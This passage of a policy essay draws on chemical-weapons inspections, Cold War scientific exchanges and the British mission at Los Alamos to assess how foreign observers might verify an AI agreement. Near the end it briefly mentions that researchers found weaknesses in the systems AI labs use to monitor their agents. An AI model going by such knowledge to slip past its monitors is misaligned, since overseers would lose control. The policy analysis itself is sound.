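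Resident observers can still miss what happens elsewhere in the country. In August 2025, chemical weapons experts from Syria's former government told the OPCW that 75 undeclared gas cylinders were at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked the new authorities to leave them in place, and in October it re-established a continuous presence in Damascus. Safety concerns delayed its trip to the base until 27 January 2026, when Syrian officials reported that the cylinders were gone. The next day, they said that someone had removed them on 24 December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard. The Syrian government, which was generally cooperating with the OPCW, opened an investigation, but it may now be impossible to establish what the cylinders contained.

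### Challenge inspections

The treaty provides a much stronger tool for undeclared sites. Any member state can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member state. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the host can vote. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country. These rules are much better for the accuser than those in MIRI's draft AI treaty, under which the United States or China could block an inspection of itself.

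The inspectors cannot come from the accusing state or the host state. The accusing state may send an observer, who can telephone its embassy and make suggestions to the team but can go only where the host allows. The host can refuse the observer, but the refusal goes into the final report. An AI agreement could copy this arrangement, with neutral inspectors to handle the secrets and one observer from the rival state to watch how the host treats the inspectors.

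The host also gets time to prepare. Under the rules for challenge inspections on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the host can dispute the site's boundary and keep the team out for up to 108 hours after it arrives in the country. Meanwhile, the inspectors can watch the exits and check departing vehicles, but they cannot search people or their private cars. Once the inspectors are inside, the host can use managed access. The inspection may last no more than 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it.

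The delay is more tolerable in chemistry because traces of a nerve agent can survive a hurried clean-up. An AI lab could delete the records of an experiment in minutes, and an employee could walk out with the weights on a drive. The lab might even have time to finish the forbidden work, since 10,000 H100 chips could complete a training run at MIRI's limit in 69 hours, on the same assumptions as before.

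#### Why nobody has asked for one

No state had requested a challenge inspection by the end of 2024, although governments have accused each other of violations, as Cuba did over the American base at Guantánamo Bay. The 2018 attack on Douma did not lead to a request either. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020), a law article, describes how a chlorine bomb there killed entire families within minutes.

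A government has several reasons not to request an inspection. It must name the site and explain its suspicions, which may reveal what its spies know. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused state moved the evidence in time, that state can present the result as proof of its innocence. The accused state may also demand an inspection in return. The OPCW treaty text allows the Executive Council to consider charging the accuser for some of the costs if the request was an abuse.

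A government can also raise a suspicion in less confrontational ways, such as asking the other government for an explanation or agreeing on a special mission, but these can be very slow. The OPCW has identified 26 problems with Syria's declarations since 2014 and had resolved only seven by March 2026. It called the allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war a serious concern but had no authority to investigate on its own initiative. An AI inspectorate that could act only when a government complained would probably have the same problem, so letting it choose some of its own targets would be better.

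#### The limits set by the United States

The US Senate attached 28 conditions when it approved the treaty in 1997, including a ban on sending samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad. Congress passed an implementing law the next year, which lets the President refuse any inspection he determines may threaten national security interests. If a site's owner does not consent, inspectors need a warrant. For a challenge inspection, this must be a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, so the accusing state might have to share evidence it would prefer to keep secret.

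The treaty allows for some of this. A host can take its constitution's rules on searches and property into account, and can protect national security during an inspection. But it must still give as much access as it can, and has no general right to turn the inspectors away. The treaty also lets inspectors send samples to approved laboratories elsewhere. This rule is in an annex, but the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* confirms that the annexes bind states as much as the main text does. Under the Senate's condition, both laboratories that analysed an American sample would have to be in the United States, which would weaken an accuser's trust in the result.

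The United States demanded these exceptions for an industry much less important to its power than AI is now. Any President could plausibly call the inspection of a frontier lab a threat to national security. A similar exception in an AI treaty would give a rival little assurance about the sites it feared most, but the Senate might not approve a treaty without one.

### Banning a method or a purpose

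Much of the OPCW's routine would work for AI with modest changes. Companies could declare their data centres and large training runs, with the largest inspected most often. Governments could reject inspectors in advance, though not just before a visit. A facility agreement could specify which logs inspectors may read and which machine they must use to read them. The confidentiality rules would need more work, because a five-year secrecy agreement and the threat of discipline are weak protection against an inspector who has memorised a training method and works for a rival state. Chemical companies have valuable methods too, but an inspector has little chance to learn them in one escorted day at a plant.

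Deciding what the inspectors would test for is harder. An AI lab that uses a forbidden method may have the same chips, staff and software as one that does not. Inspectors could search code for methods already on a list, but they have no database comparable to the OPCW's, and a list could not include a method unknown outside the lab. The list would also be slow to change. Adding a chemical to the schedules takes about a year even if no country objects, because the procedure includes 90 days for objections and another 180 before the change takes effect.

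The chemical treaty bans the use of any toxic chemical to kill or harm people, even if it is not on the treaty's schedules, the lists that inspectors use mainly to decide where to look. In February 2026, five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a frog toxin that is not on the schedules. The Director-General replied that any toxic chemical used this way counts as a chemical weapon, wherever it came from.

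An AI treaty could likewise ban a purpose, such as automating the design of more capable models, and use lists of large training runs and known methods to decide which labs to inspect. But to work out what researchers were trying to do, inspectors would need to read their plans, code and messages, which is the kind of material that managed access is designed to keep from inspectors.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, propose that international inspectors review AI developers' code and interview key staff. They suggest limiting access to protect trade secrets, so that inspectors could confirm that no unauthorised training run was under way without seeing exactly what the computers were doing. That could be enough to enforce a limit on the size of training runs, but to enforce a ban on a type of research, inspectors would have to find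 out what the computers were doing. Wasil and colleagues also note that a developer could finish forbidden work in an organisation that has not registered as an AI developer, where routine inspectors would have no reason to go.

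## Soviet, Russian and American scientists in each other's laboratories

Scientists who do similar work are best able to tell what other researchers are trying to do. From 1959 until about 2014, American scientists worked with Soviet and then Russian colleagues in each other's institutes, at nuclear test sites and eventually in the laboratories that designed the weapons. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos as allies during the Second World War, but these visitors came from the host country's main enemy. Most were colleagues rather than inspectors, although both governments used what the visitors saw.

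### The academy exchanges

The US National Academy of Sciences and the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed their first exchange agreement in July 1959. Each would send about 20 prominent scientists over two years to lecture and look at research in progress, and a few others for stays of up to a year. The National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004) includes the text of the agreement. Exchange visits peaked in the mid-1970s at 167 person-months a year in each direction, or about 14 visitors in each country at any time. Budget cuts at the academy's American funder then reduced that figure to 50.

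The sending academy nominated its scientists, and the receiving academy could reject them. According to *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* (Byrnes, 1976), the Soviet Academy picked the fields in which the Soviet Union was weakest and assigned scholars to a "mission" abroad, while the American academy tried to help any competent scientist who wanted to go. The topics listed in the first agreement fit this description. Both sides asked to study solid-state physics and cancer, but the Soviets also asked for automatic control and information theory, and the Americans for weather prediction and the science of lakes. A rival choosing observers for an AI lab would probably behave like the Soviet Academy, because the engineers best able to judge a training run would also gain the most from seeing one.

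The FBI watched Soviet visitors, and Americans in the Soviet Union complained of interference by security officials. A US intelligence committee screened proposed visits to America. It formally reviewed about 7% of them and found significant problems with a third of those, or roughly 2% of the total. The government usually changed the visitor's programme rather than refusing the visit.

Six scientists and officials with high security clearances reviewed the results of the exchanges for the National Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). They found that a substantial number of the Soviet visitors in one university programme had intelligence tasks. Some visitors strayed from their agreed subjects, and a few did plainly illegal things, such as trying to examine secure containers. But the group found little evidence that any of this had helped a particular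 Soviet weapon. Ordinary espionage and illegal trade had done far more damage. American participants also provided "significant intelligence reporting" on Soviet military technology, so Soviet officials had some reason to be suspicious.

The low losses are only mildly encouraging for AI, because screening had kept visitors away from the most sensitive work and the intelligence agencies had not looked hard for leaks through open scientific contact. The group also warned that losses could grow if universities moved into areas of direct military use, where frontier AI labs already work.

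Critics thought the exchanges favoured the Soviet Union even without spying. The Heritage Foundation's *US-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow* (1986) made this argument, and a 1977 review for the American academy had already concluded that Americans probably taught more than they learned. That review still judged the programme worthwhile, largely because it let Americans keep up with Soviet science. According to the National Research Council history, a later academy panel preferred "security by accomplishment" to "security by secrecy". A country can rely on accomplishment when it makes discoveries faster than its rival can absorb them. This is harder for a lab whose lead is a matter of months and depends on a few unpublished methods.

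### Seismic stations near Semipalatinsk

American scientists got close to a Soviet nuclear test site before their government did. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around the site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. The first opened on 9 July. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes instruments in boreholes up to 100 metres deep, with Soviet staff living at each station and Americans based at a nearby headquarters. American foundations provided most of the US money, and the two sides planned three matching stations near the Nevada test site.

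The Soviet Union was not testing when the stations opened. In February 1987, as it prepared to resume testing, it ordered the Americans to switch off their equipment for at least three days, according to The Press' *Soviets to resume N-testing* (1987). The host could therefore stop the monitoring whenever it planned a test. This mattered little here, because distant stations could still detect a large explosion, and the order itself was a sign that one was coming.

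The stations were useful mainly for studying the ground. A treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the United States estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves that had travelled thousands of kilometres. In 1974 these estimates were uncertain by a factor of two, so a test estimated at 150 kilotons could have been anything from 75 to 300. Rock under Kazakhstan also seemed to weaken the waves less than rock under Nevada, so the same bomb would look bigger there. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of a "likely violation". Cochran (1990), in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols*, argued that the accusation was false and resulted from misjudging this difference. Cochran worked for the NRDC and had helped set up the stations, but Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had also concluded that Soviet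 tests were consistent with the limit.

By 1990 the US government was paying for a successor network at other sites inside the Soviet Union. The network was to operate during every Soviet test. Cochran put the uncertainty in estimates of a test's size at about 15% when analysts combined data from stations this close with the known sizes of earlier tests.

Observers could do something similar for AI. If a leading state let its rival measure the electricity use and network traffic of one declared training run, the rival could better interpret its satellite data and spies' reports about other sites. The observers would not have to be present when a violation occurred, and they would see little of the research. This would be less reliable than it was for explosions, because training methods change much faster than the geology of a test site.

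### The Joint Verification Experiment

The two governments preferred different ways of measuring the size of a nuclear test. The Soviet Union favoured recording seismic waves, which does not require foreigners to go near the bomb. The United States wanted to lower a cable into a hole a few metres from the bomb. The explosion crushes the cable from the bottom up, and scientists use the speed at which it shortens to calculate the speed of the shock wave and, from that, the size of the explosion. In 1988 the two governments tried both methods on one explosion in Nevada and another near Semipalatinsk.

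The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that 45 Soviet personnel were in Nevada shortly before the first explosion. They had begun arriving in April and lived in Mercury, the test site's small government town. The United States carried out six other nuclear tests while they were there and made them stay in Mercury during each one. Americans needed an invitation to go inside the fence around the Soviet trailers. Another fence, with signs authorising deadly force, enclosed the cables that ran to the bomb.

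The rules also let each side search the other's luggage. In July, Soviet inspectors found tools, wire and samples of soil and rock in crates belonging to three Americans. US officials called it a misunderstanding, but the three did not go back to Semipalatinsk, and the experiment continued without them. As at Votkinsk, the host could remove individuals without ending the arrangement.

Los Alamos supplied the bomb for the Nevada test on 17 August. Siegfried Hecker, then its director, sat in the control room opposite the Soviet visitors and worried that the explosion would exceed the limit. He told Phippen (2020), in *Doomed to Cooperate*, that a failure to explode would have been worse, because it would have damaged faith in the whole American arsenal. Britain had resisted inspections between the world wars for fear of this kind of exposure, and an AI company might be just as reluctant to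 let a rival watch an expensive training run fail.

The experiment helped to settle how the two sides would verify the 1974 treaty, which came into force in December 1990. Cochran thought it had achieved too little. He noted that each government had told the other the sizes of five earlier tests, but that the US administration kept these figures and the experiment's results secret, although the Soviet Union did not object to their release. He also argued that the United States had insisted on the cable method to delay a complete test ban, and quoted Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, who had written in 1988 that time spent on monitoring techniques would make it easier to "stave off" stricter limits. A government that did not want to slow its AI programme could likewise spend years negotiating over how observers should work.

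### Inside the weapons laboratories

Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in the experiment, later said its main result was the chance for personal contact with American nuclear physicists. In 1990 he invited visiting Americans to Sarov, a city left off Soviet maps because it housed a weapons laboratory. Hecker wanted to go, but Washington did not give him permission until the Soviet Union was collapsing and President George H. W. Bush had begun to worry that unemployed weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad.

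In February 1992 the directors of the two Russian weapons laboratories visited Los Alamos and Livermore, the American laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Two weeks later the Los Alamos and Livermore directors, Siegfried Hecker and John Nuckolls, flew to Russia with four colleagues. At the second Russian laboratory, in Snezhinsk, the two sides drew up a long list of joint projects, including the safety of warheads during dismantling. Hecker (2017) recalls hearing that US National Security Council staff declared that the list did not exist and threw it in a wastepaper basket. The energy secretary, James Watkins, approved cooperation only in fundamental science, and the laboratories began with joint physics experiments.

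The Americans learned things in a few days that the inspectors at the Votkinsk gate could not have learned in years. They had assumed that Russian weapons designers would be far behind in computer modelling because their computers were poor. But the Russians showed them three-dimensional calculations of implosions, the inward collapse that sets off a bomb, and Hecker called the calculations "exquisite". When he asked how they had managed this on computers 1,000 times worse, the Russians replied that Americans had become lazy, while Russians had been forced to think better. Counting Russian computers would have given a badly misleading picture of their modelling ability, and counting chips could do the same at an AI lab with unusually efficient methods.

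Hecker also found the Russians deeply patriotic, and the care they took over the safety of their weapons reassured him. Washington was worried about a brain drain, and such patriotic scientists were less likely to sell their knowledge to another country. Hecker says the brain drain never happened, and he credits both the scientists' patriotism and the relationships between the laboratories. It is hard to know how much the relationships added. Hecker had wanted to cooperate before he went, and his hosts chose what to show him.

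From 1994 the work expanded to securing Russia's nuclear material. Hecker puts the plutonium at close to 150,000 kilograms and says that a bomb needs about six, so there was enough for some 25,000 bombs. The Russian laboratories could accept help with this more easily than questions about weapon design, and both countries wanted to keep the material away from thieves. Hecker admits that each side risked the other learning something it shouldn't.

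Western governments also paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, through the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. One objection is that this money subsidises institutes that still make weapons, by paying salaries they would otherwise have to cover themselves. The main reply is that unpaid bomb designers are a danger to everyone. Both can be true, and the matter is hard to settle by audit because success would mean that scientists had turned down offers nobody else knew about.

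### American monitors at Novouralsk

The longest American stay inside a sensitive Russian site was to monitor a uranium sale. In 1993 Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled warheads and sell it to the United States as reactor fuel over 20 years. This was equivalent to 20,000 warheads, at the US Energy Department's rate of about 25 kilograms per warhead. The American monitors were there to check that the fuel came from weapons material.

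In August 1996 the Energy Department opened a permanent office at a plant in Novouralsk, one of Russia's closed nuclear cities. Two to four Americans usually staffed it for two months at a time and could visit the plant every day. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), an audit for Congress, counted 55 people who had served there by March 1999. At the other three plants in the programme, Americans could make up to six visits a year, each lasting at most five days, and had to give 30 working days' notice.

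| What the Americans wanted to know | What they could check by 1999 |
|---|---|
| Did the uranium come from warheads? | They could see containers of weapon parts and metal chips cut from them, but not the dismantling or the cutting |
| Was it weapons-grade? | Yes, with American detectors that Russian technicians operated while the monitors watched |
| Was the plant diluting it? | Daily at Novouralsk, and during visits to two other plants |
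| How much was it diluting? | From Russian records; an automatic monitor at Novouralsk was not yet in routine use |

The Novouralsk plant was due to dilute only 12 of the 30 tonnes planned for 1999. The other 18 tonnes would go through plants where foreigners could be present for no more than 30 days in the year. Automatic monitors were supposed to fill this gap, but the first had arrived two years late and Russia had not agreed a schedule for the others. The two governments were still arguing about how the United States could use the monitors' data and what would happen if the data differed from the plant's own records.

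Russia kept a good deal hidden. The shape of a weapon part was secret, so the Americans suggested covering the parts while workers cut them up, but Russia's atomic ministry had not agreed. About a third of the fuel delivered by the end of 1998 had left before monitoring arrangements were in place at the plants. The US government had deliberately accepted this because it preferred to get the material out of Russia quickly. GAO found that American officials were confident the plants were diluting weapons-grade uranium, but would not be highly confident that all the fuel came from it until the automatic monitors were working.

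Russia granted some of the access in return for money. In October 1996 it accepted stricter monitoring in exchange for a $100 million advance on later deliveries. By February 1998 the Energy Department reported that Russia had carried out 95% of the measures tied to the payment. Russia expected about $12 billion from the whole deal, so it had a strong reason not to expel the monitors. A leading AI state would be harder to persuade with money, since it would be richer than Russia was in 1996 and would have more to lose from a leak. Its rival could still offer something that state wanted, such as access to minerals or a market, in instalments that would stop if the observers had to leave.

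Russians had matching rights in the United States, where they checked that American plants turned the uranium into reactor fuel and not new weapons. They used these rights much less than the Americans used theirs, making seven visits between 1996 and 1998. The United States had no need for more weapons uranium, so the Russians had little to find.

The Moscow Times' *Uranium Shipment Signals End of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Deal* (2013) reported that the final shipment left St Petersburg in November 2013. The deal had lasted through the 2008 war in Georgia and many smaller quarrels. It ended a few months before Russia annexed Crimea, so nobody knows whether the monitoring would have survived the annexation.

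### Did trust restrain either government?

Hecker's strongest claim is that scientists built trust where none had existed and got politicians to follow. The 1988 experiment partly supports him. Scientists showed that the measurements worked, and weapons designers who had met at the test sites were ready to cooperate when the Soviet Union collapsed. But Gorbachev and Reagan had already decided to let them meet, and none of these friendships is known to have stopped either government from doing what it wanted.

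During the Cold War, the exchanges mostly followed politics. Byrnes found that the number of people exchanged tended to change about two years after relations between the governments did. In 1967, as the Vietnam War worsened, academic exchanges were 30% below their average for the previous nine years. Governments could also act much faster, whether or not participants had done anything wrong. Byrnes recounts that the Soviet government expelled two American exchange participants, three British and one French in the summer of 1960, while it was trying the pilot of an American U-2 spy plane.

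Some Americans wanted a firmer guarantee. In 1962 a New York advertising executive proposed that Soviet and American leaders send their children or other close relatives to live in each other's capitals as "peace hostages". Supporters planned to charter eight ships for 8,000 volunteers, but the Soviet government did not respond.

Some contact continued even when relations were bad. In February 1980 the American academy suspended joint seminars in protest at the Soviet government's exile of the physicist Andrei Sakharov, and kept the suspension until 1985. It let individual scientists decide whether to travel, and many went. It also exempted a new series of private talks on arms control, which began in January 1982 and had reached 30 meetings by 2004. The talks let each side explain itself when official relations were poor, but the participants did not live in each other's laboratories, and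 neither government had to reveal secrets for the talks to continue.

Cooperation between the weapons laboratories needed much more goodwill, and the cooperation was already fading before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the science centre in Moscow, and the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Renewing ties among American and Russian nuclear scientists* describes Hecker's Russian colleagues trying in 2012 to persuade their government to restart joint work. After 2014 cooperation almost stopped. AI observers who depended on friendly relations would probably lose their access in the same way, just when the rival was most anxious about what the leader was doing.

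Hecker was then editing a history of the cooperation with Russian colleagues. After the annexation they told him that they could no longer work on it, but that he should go ahead and use the articles they had already sent him, which Russian officials had cleared for publication.

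## British scientists at Los Alamos, 1943 to 1946

Nineteen British scientists worked at Los Alamos during the Second World War and helped to design the first atomic bombs. This is the closest precedent for foreign nationals working inside a leading state's most secret laboratory. The British had jobs there, whereas the Americans who visited Russian weapons laboratories in the 1990s were guests whose hosts chose what to show them. One of the 19 was a Soviet spy. Within a year of the war's end, Congress passed a law that shut them all out.

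### The Quebec Agreement

Britain at first led research on the atomic bomb. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out that a bomb would need only a small amount of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. A British committee concluded the following year that a bomb was feasible, and its reports helped to persuade the United States to start a full programme, which soon overtook Britain's. By late 1943 the Americans expected to spend more than $1 billion in total, while Britain was spending about £500,000 a year (Fakley, *The British Mission*, 1983).

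As the American project grew, its managers saw less reason to share information with Britain. The minister in charge of the British work warned Churchill in July 1942 that Britain would soon have little left to bargain with, and by early 1943 the exchange had almost stopped. Churchill appealed to Roosevelt. Some senior Americans had also decided that a few British scientists, including Peierls and James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, would be useful enough to justify letting them see the bomb's design.

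Churchill and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. The International Churchill Society's *80th Anniversary of US-UK Agreement about Development of Nuclear Weapons* (2023) reprints the text. The two countries promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell anyone else about it without each other's consent. Britain let the American president decide its share of any commercial benefits. Scientists in the two countries who worked on the same part of the research could exchange everything they knew about it. A joint committee had to approve separate arrangements for sharing information about the design and running of large plants, so Britain had no general right to see them.

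### Inside the fence

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, first wanted the British to work as a separate team under Chadwick. Los Alamos instead spread them through its existing groups, and Fakley counts six who became heads of joint groups. Elsewhere in the project, British access varied by site.

| Work | British staff | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb design, Los Alamos | 19 | Most groups, but not those preparing and studying plutonium |
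| Electromagnetic separation of uranium, Berkeley and Oak Ridge | About 35 | Complete |
| Gaseous diffusion, another way to separate uranium, New York | About 15 for a few weeks, then a handful | Complete for three people |
| Plutonium production reactors, Hanford | None in residence | Officially, almost none |

The laboratory gave its visitors this much because it needed them. Nuclear physicists knew little about explosions, and Peierls was an expert on how metals flow under the pressure of a blast. *Who Invented the Trinity Nuclear Test's Christy Gadget?* (2021) describes a letter of February 1944 in which Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, praised this expertise to Groves to recruit Peierls. James Tuck suggested the explosive lenses that squeezed the plutonium evenly from all sides. Groves later said the United States could have managed without the British. American scientists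 almost unanimously disagreed and thought the bomb would have taken materially longer without them, according to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study for Congress by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

The same study quotes Oppenheimer as saying that the mission had "complete access to all information and all reports", even in areas where its members did no work. Yet plutonium metallurgy was a weak point of Britain's own bomb programme after the war. British scientists evidently learned less from reading about the metal than they would have from handling it. Inspectors with read-only access to an AI lab might likewise learn less than its researchers do, although a training method is much easier to learn from a document than metalworking is.

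Limits on sharing information worked better between sites than inside Los Alamos. About 200,000 people worked on the American, British and Canadian projects, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought that only a few hundred could have betrayed secrets of sweeping importance. The spy Klaus Fuchs was not yet one of the best informed when he worked in New York in early 1944. Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* quotes a Soviet intelligence report in which he complains that the Americans were keeping a lot from the British. The Nuclear Weapon Archive adds that he did not know about the implosion design, the use of plutonium in weapons or the Hanford reactors. He learned about the first two at Los Alamos.

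Hanford was less well protected than the official rules suggest. Allan Nunn May, a British physicist based in Canada who was also a Soviet spy, made three visits to the Chicago laboratory that had done much of the science behind Hanford's reactors. He came to understand some of the problems the laboratory's staff had solved.

### A promise that Congress had not seen

Britain had a written promise that cooperation would outlast the war. At Hyde Park, New York, in September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement" (Atomic Archive, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944). Roosevelt died in April 1945, and when the British raised the agreement that June, American officials could not find their copy. It turned up years later in the papers of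 Roosevelt's naval aide, apparently filed there because someone thought "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the bomb project, had to do with naval guns.

Harry Truman, the new president, signed a fresh promise of "full and effective cooperation" in November 1945. Five months later Britain asked for help with plutonium plants. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, records Truman's reply that the phrase covered only basic science and that nobody had told him it meant anything more. American officials also worried about putting plutonium plants in a country so exposed to attack. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, protested that Britain had given up its own wartime work to help the Americans and was entitled to something in return.

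The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, often called the McMahon Act, barred the US government from sharing nuclear secrets with any foreign country, including allies. The British scientists could no longer read even the reports they had written themselves (Piccolo, 2023, *Los Alamos and the British Mission*). Most had already gone home, and the last, Ernest Titterton, left in April 1947.

Members of Congress did not know the terms of the Quebec Agreement when they passed the Act. Some senior members were horrified when they later learned that it gave Britain a veto over the use of the bomb. The British side had been almost as secretive. In a 1954 parliamentary debate (Hansard 1954), a former minister insisted that even the War Cabinet had not heard about the agreement, while Churchill maintained that he had sent the Cabinet a telegram. An agreement to admit observers to AI labs would need the legislature's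 approval from the start, because a contrary law would override a president's secret promise. A later legislature could still withdraw that approval.

#### What Britain could do about it

Uranium was Britain's best means of putting pressure on the United States. Under a July 1946 arrangement, Britain received half of all new ore. Its programme was too small to use that much, so the ore piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. In late 1947 the United States reopened talks, largely to obtain Britain's surplus ore.

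The resulting deal of January 1948 gave the Americans most of the ore and replaced the Quebec Agreement, ending Britain's veto. In return, Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas. Arneson admits that, because of the 1946 Act, the United States in practice shared less than Britain wanted. Cooperation on weapon design remained illegal. Britain had used up its main source of pressure without regaining what it had lost. A state whose observers lose access to an AI lab could face the same difficulty if the host's government wants a deal but the law prevents it.

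### What the scientists took home

The Act could stop new information from reaching Britain, but 19 people still had the knowledge they had gained at Los Alamos. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build a bomb. William Penney, who had worked on the effects of the explosions at Los Alamos, led the design. Britain tested a plutonium implosion bomb off Australia in October 1952. Fakley says nobody disputes that the wartime work benefited Britain considerably, and that the postwar programme would have been very different without it.

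Some of the knowledge reached Britain in written notes. *Fermi at Los Alamos and the early Britain's way to nuclear energy* (2008) describes notes that Anthony French, a young member of the British mission, took at Enrico Fermi's Los Alamos lectures on neutron physics. French wrote up a final version in England in 1947, the year the US Atomic Energy Act took effect, and a copy ended up among Chadwick's papers.

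Sharing resumed in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and Congress had amended the law that banned it. According to Fakley, when the two countries compared their work, they found that they had developed remarkably similar weapons during eleven years apart. The ban had made Britain spend years rediscovering what the United States already knew, but it had not kept Britain from getting the bomb. It might have been more effective if Congress had passed it before the British scientists arrived.

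These leaks went to the observers' own government, and the Americans could have expected them when they invited the British in. They accepted the risk because Britain was an ally and Germany might get the bomb first. Fuchs leaked information to a third state, which the Quebec Agreement prohibited and neither government intended.

### Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs was a German communist who fled to Britain in 1933. He joined the British bomb project in 1941 and, by his own account, decided to inform the Soviet Union as soon as he learned what the work was for. He was at Los Alamos from August 1944 to June 1946, and stayed after most of the British mission had left because the new American director asked him to. Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division, called him "one of the most valuable men in my division" and said he "knew everything we did". Fuchs did not work on the hydrogen bomb, but he could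 read the documents about it.

In 1941 a Soviet agent in London had already passed Moscow the British report that a bomb was feasible. The historian David Holloway explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that Fuchs supplied much that was new. Some plutonium atoms split without any outside trigger, which can set off a chain reaction too early and ruin a simple bomb. Soviet scientists had no plutonium to test and learned of this problem only from Fuchs's information. He also sent a detailed description of the implosion bomb that solved it, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, followed that design. In 1948, from Britain, he passed on what he knew about American ideas for a hydrogen bomb.

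#### The time it saved

Estimates of how much time spies saved the Soviet Union are similar, even though they come from people with very different reasons to exaggerate or play down the damage. Oppenheimer and Groves each thought that Fuchs alone had saved it about a year. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said one to two years, according to Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a November 1950 newspaper report. The congressional study estimated that four people together had saved 18 months or more: Fuchs, May, the American machinist David Greenglass, and Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who had fled east and whom the study only suspected of earlier spying. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov says in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) that spies had saved one or two years at most. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of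 six months to two years.

Fuchs's information did not save the Soviet Union more time because the country lacked other things too, including uranium. In August 1945 it did not know where it would get enough. Holloway recounts that Soviet investigators found 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, and that the head of the Soviet project thought this had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Most estimates of the time saved by Fuchs's information are about the same. By 1951 the programme employed more than 600,000 people, many of them mining or looking for uranium. The Soviet Union tested a bomb three years before Britain did, although Britain had many more people with first-hand experience of Los Alamos.

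A stolen training method would also be of little use to a state without chips, but a rival that already had large data centres could start using it within weeks. One critic of *AI 2040* put the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months, so a leak that saved a rival a year would more than erase it.

#### The failure of vetting

Britain assured the Manhattan Project that Fuchs was trustworthy, and the Americans accepted this without asking what evidence it had. The congressional study attributes their acceptance to Britain's status as a sovereign country. It also reports that British officials had seen a Gestapo claim that Fuchs was a communist but had no way to check it. Nancy Greenspan's biography *Atomic Spy* is much more critical of the British. It argues that MI5, the British security service, ignored the danger because it wanted to use Fuchs's talent, and then hid its concerns from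 the Americans. A CIA officer who reviewed the book in 2021 agrees on this point but disputes several of its other arguments.

The next check on Fuchs was no better. In November 1947, when the McMahon Act was in force, he returned to the United States in a British delegation that discussed which wartime secrets could safely be made public. The Atomic Energy Commission cleared him for the visit, and FBI files contain no sign that the commission had asked the bureau to check his name.

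Fuchs's behaviour did not give him away either, and he had a reputation for obeying security rules scrupulously. American codebreakers found him in intercepted Soviet messages more than three years after he had left Los Alamos. According to The National Archives, which hold MI5's file on the case, the British investigation itself produced no evidence of spying, and his conviction in 1950 rested entirely on his confession. A host that relied on watching its observers for suspicious conduct would probably have missed him too.

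Klaus Fuchs's arrest led to the suspension of atomic talks between the United States, Britain and Canada. British government historians argue in *What's the Context?* (2020) that the arrest did not fundamentally change the relationship, which American reluctance to share had already strained. But it gave members of Congress who opposed sharing a very good argument.

An AI company that admitted foreign observers would have to worry about spies among the observers and in the government that sent them. Keeping foreigners out, as much current American and Chinese security policy tries to do, would reduce that risk but not remove it. Greenglass, an American, passed sketches of the bomb's explosive lenses to the same courier Fuchs used.

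### Contributors and inspectors

Britain wanted the American bomb programme to succeed as quickly as possible. The United States had not promised to limit the programme, so the British scientists at Los Alamos were not there to check on anyone. A rival's observers in an AI lab would be there partly to make sure that certain work did not happen, so their hosts would have much less reason to be open with them.

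British scientists gained more access at Los Alamos by doing useful work than American inspectors gained at Votkinsk through a treaty right to inspect. The British were running groups inside the laboratory within months, while the inspectors spent 21 years outside the gate. But the British stayed less than three and a half years, and their access depended on how useful they were. The United States cut Britain off when its help seemed unnecessary, brought it back when the project needed it, shut it out after the war, and resumed sharing once Britain had its own hydrogen bomb.

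Rival scientists could not easily earn their place in an AI lab in the same way. If they helped to build better models, they would speed up the race that the agreement was supposed to slow, and would learn the methods that the host most wanted to protect. Work on safety is more promising. METR's researchers helped Anthropic and OpenAI by finding weaknesses in the systems that both companies use to monitor their own agents. A Chinese expert with the same skill might be useful to a host, although a list of such weaknesses would also help anyone planning an attack on the lab. As AI agents take over more of this work, a host will have less need of foreign experts, so an observer admitted only for being useful could expect to lose access when observing the lab mattered most.

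## American and Chinese rules that keep foreigners out

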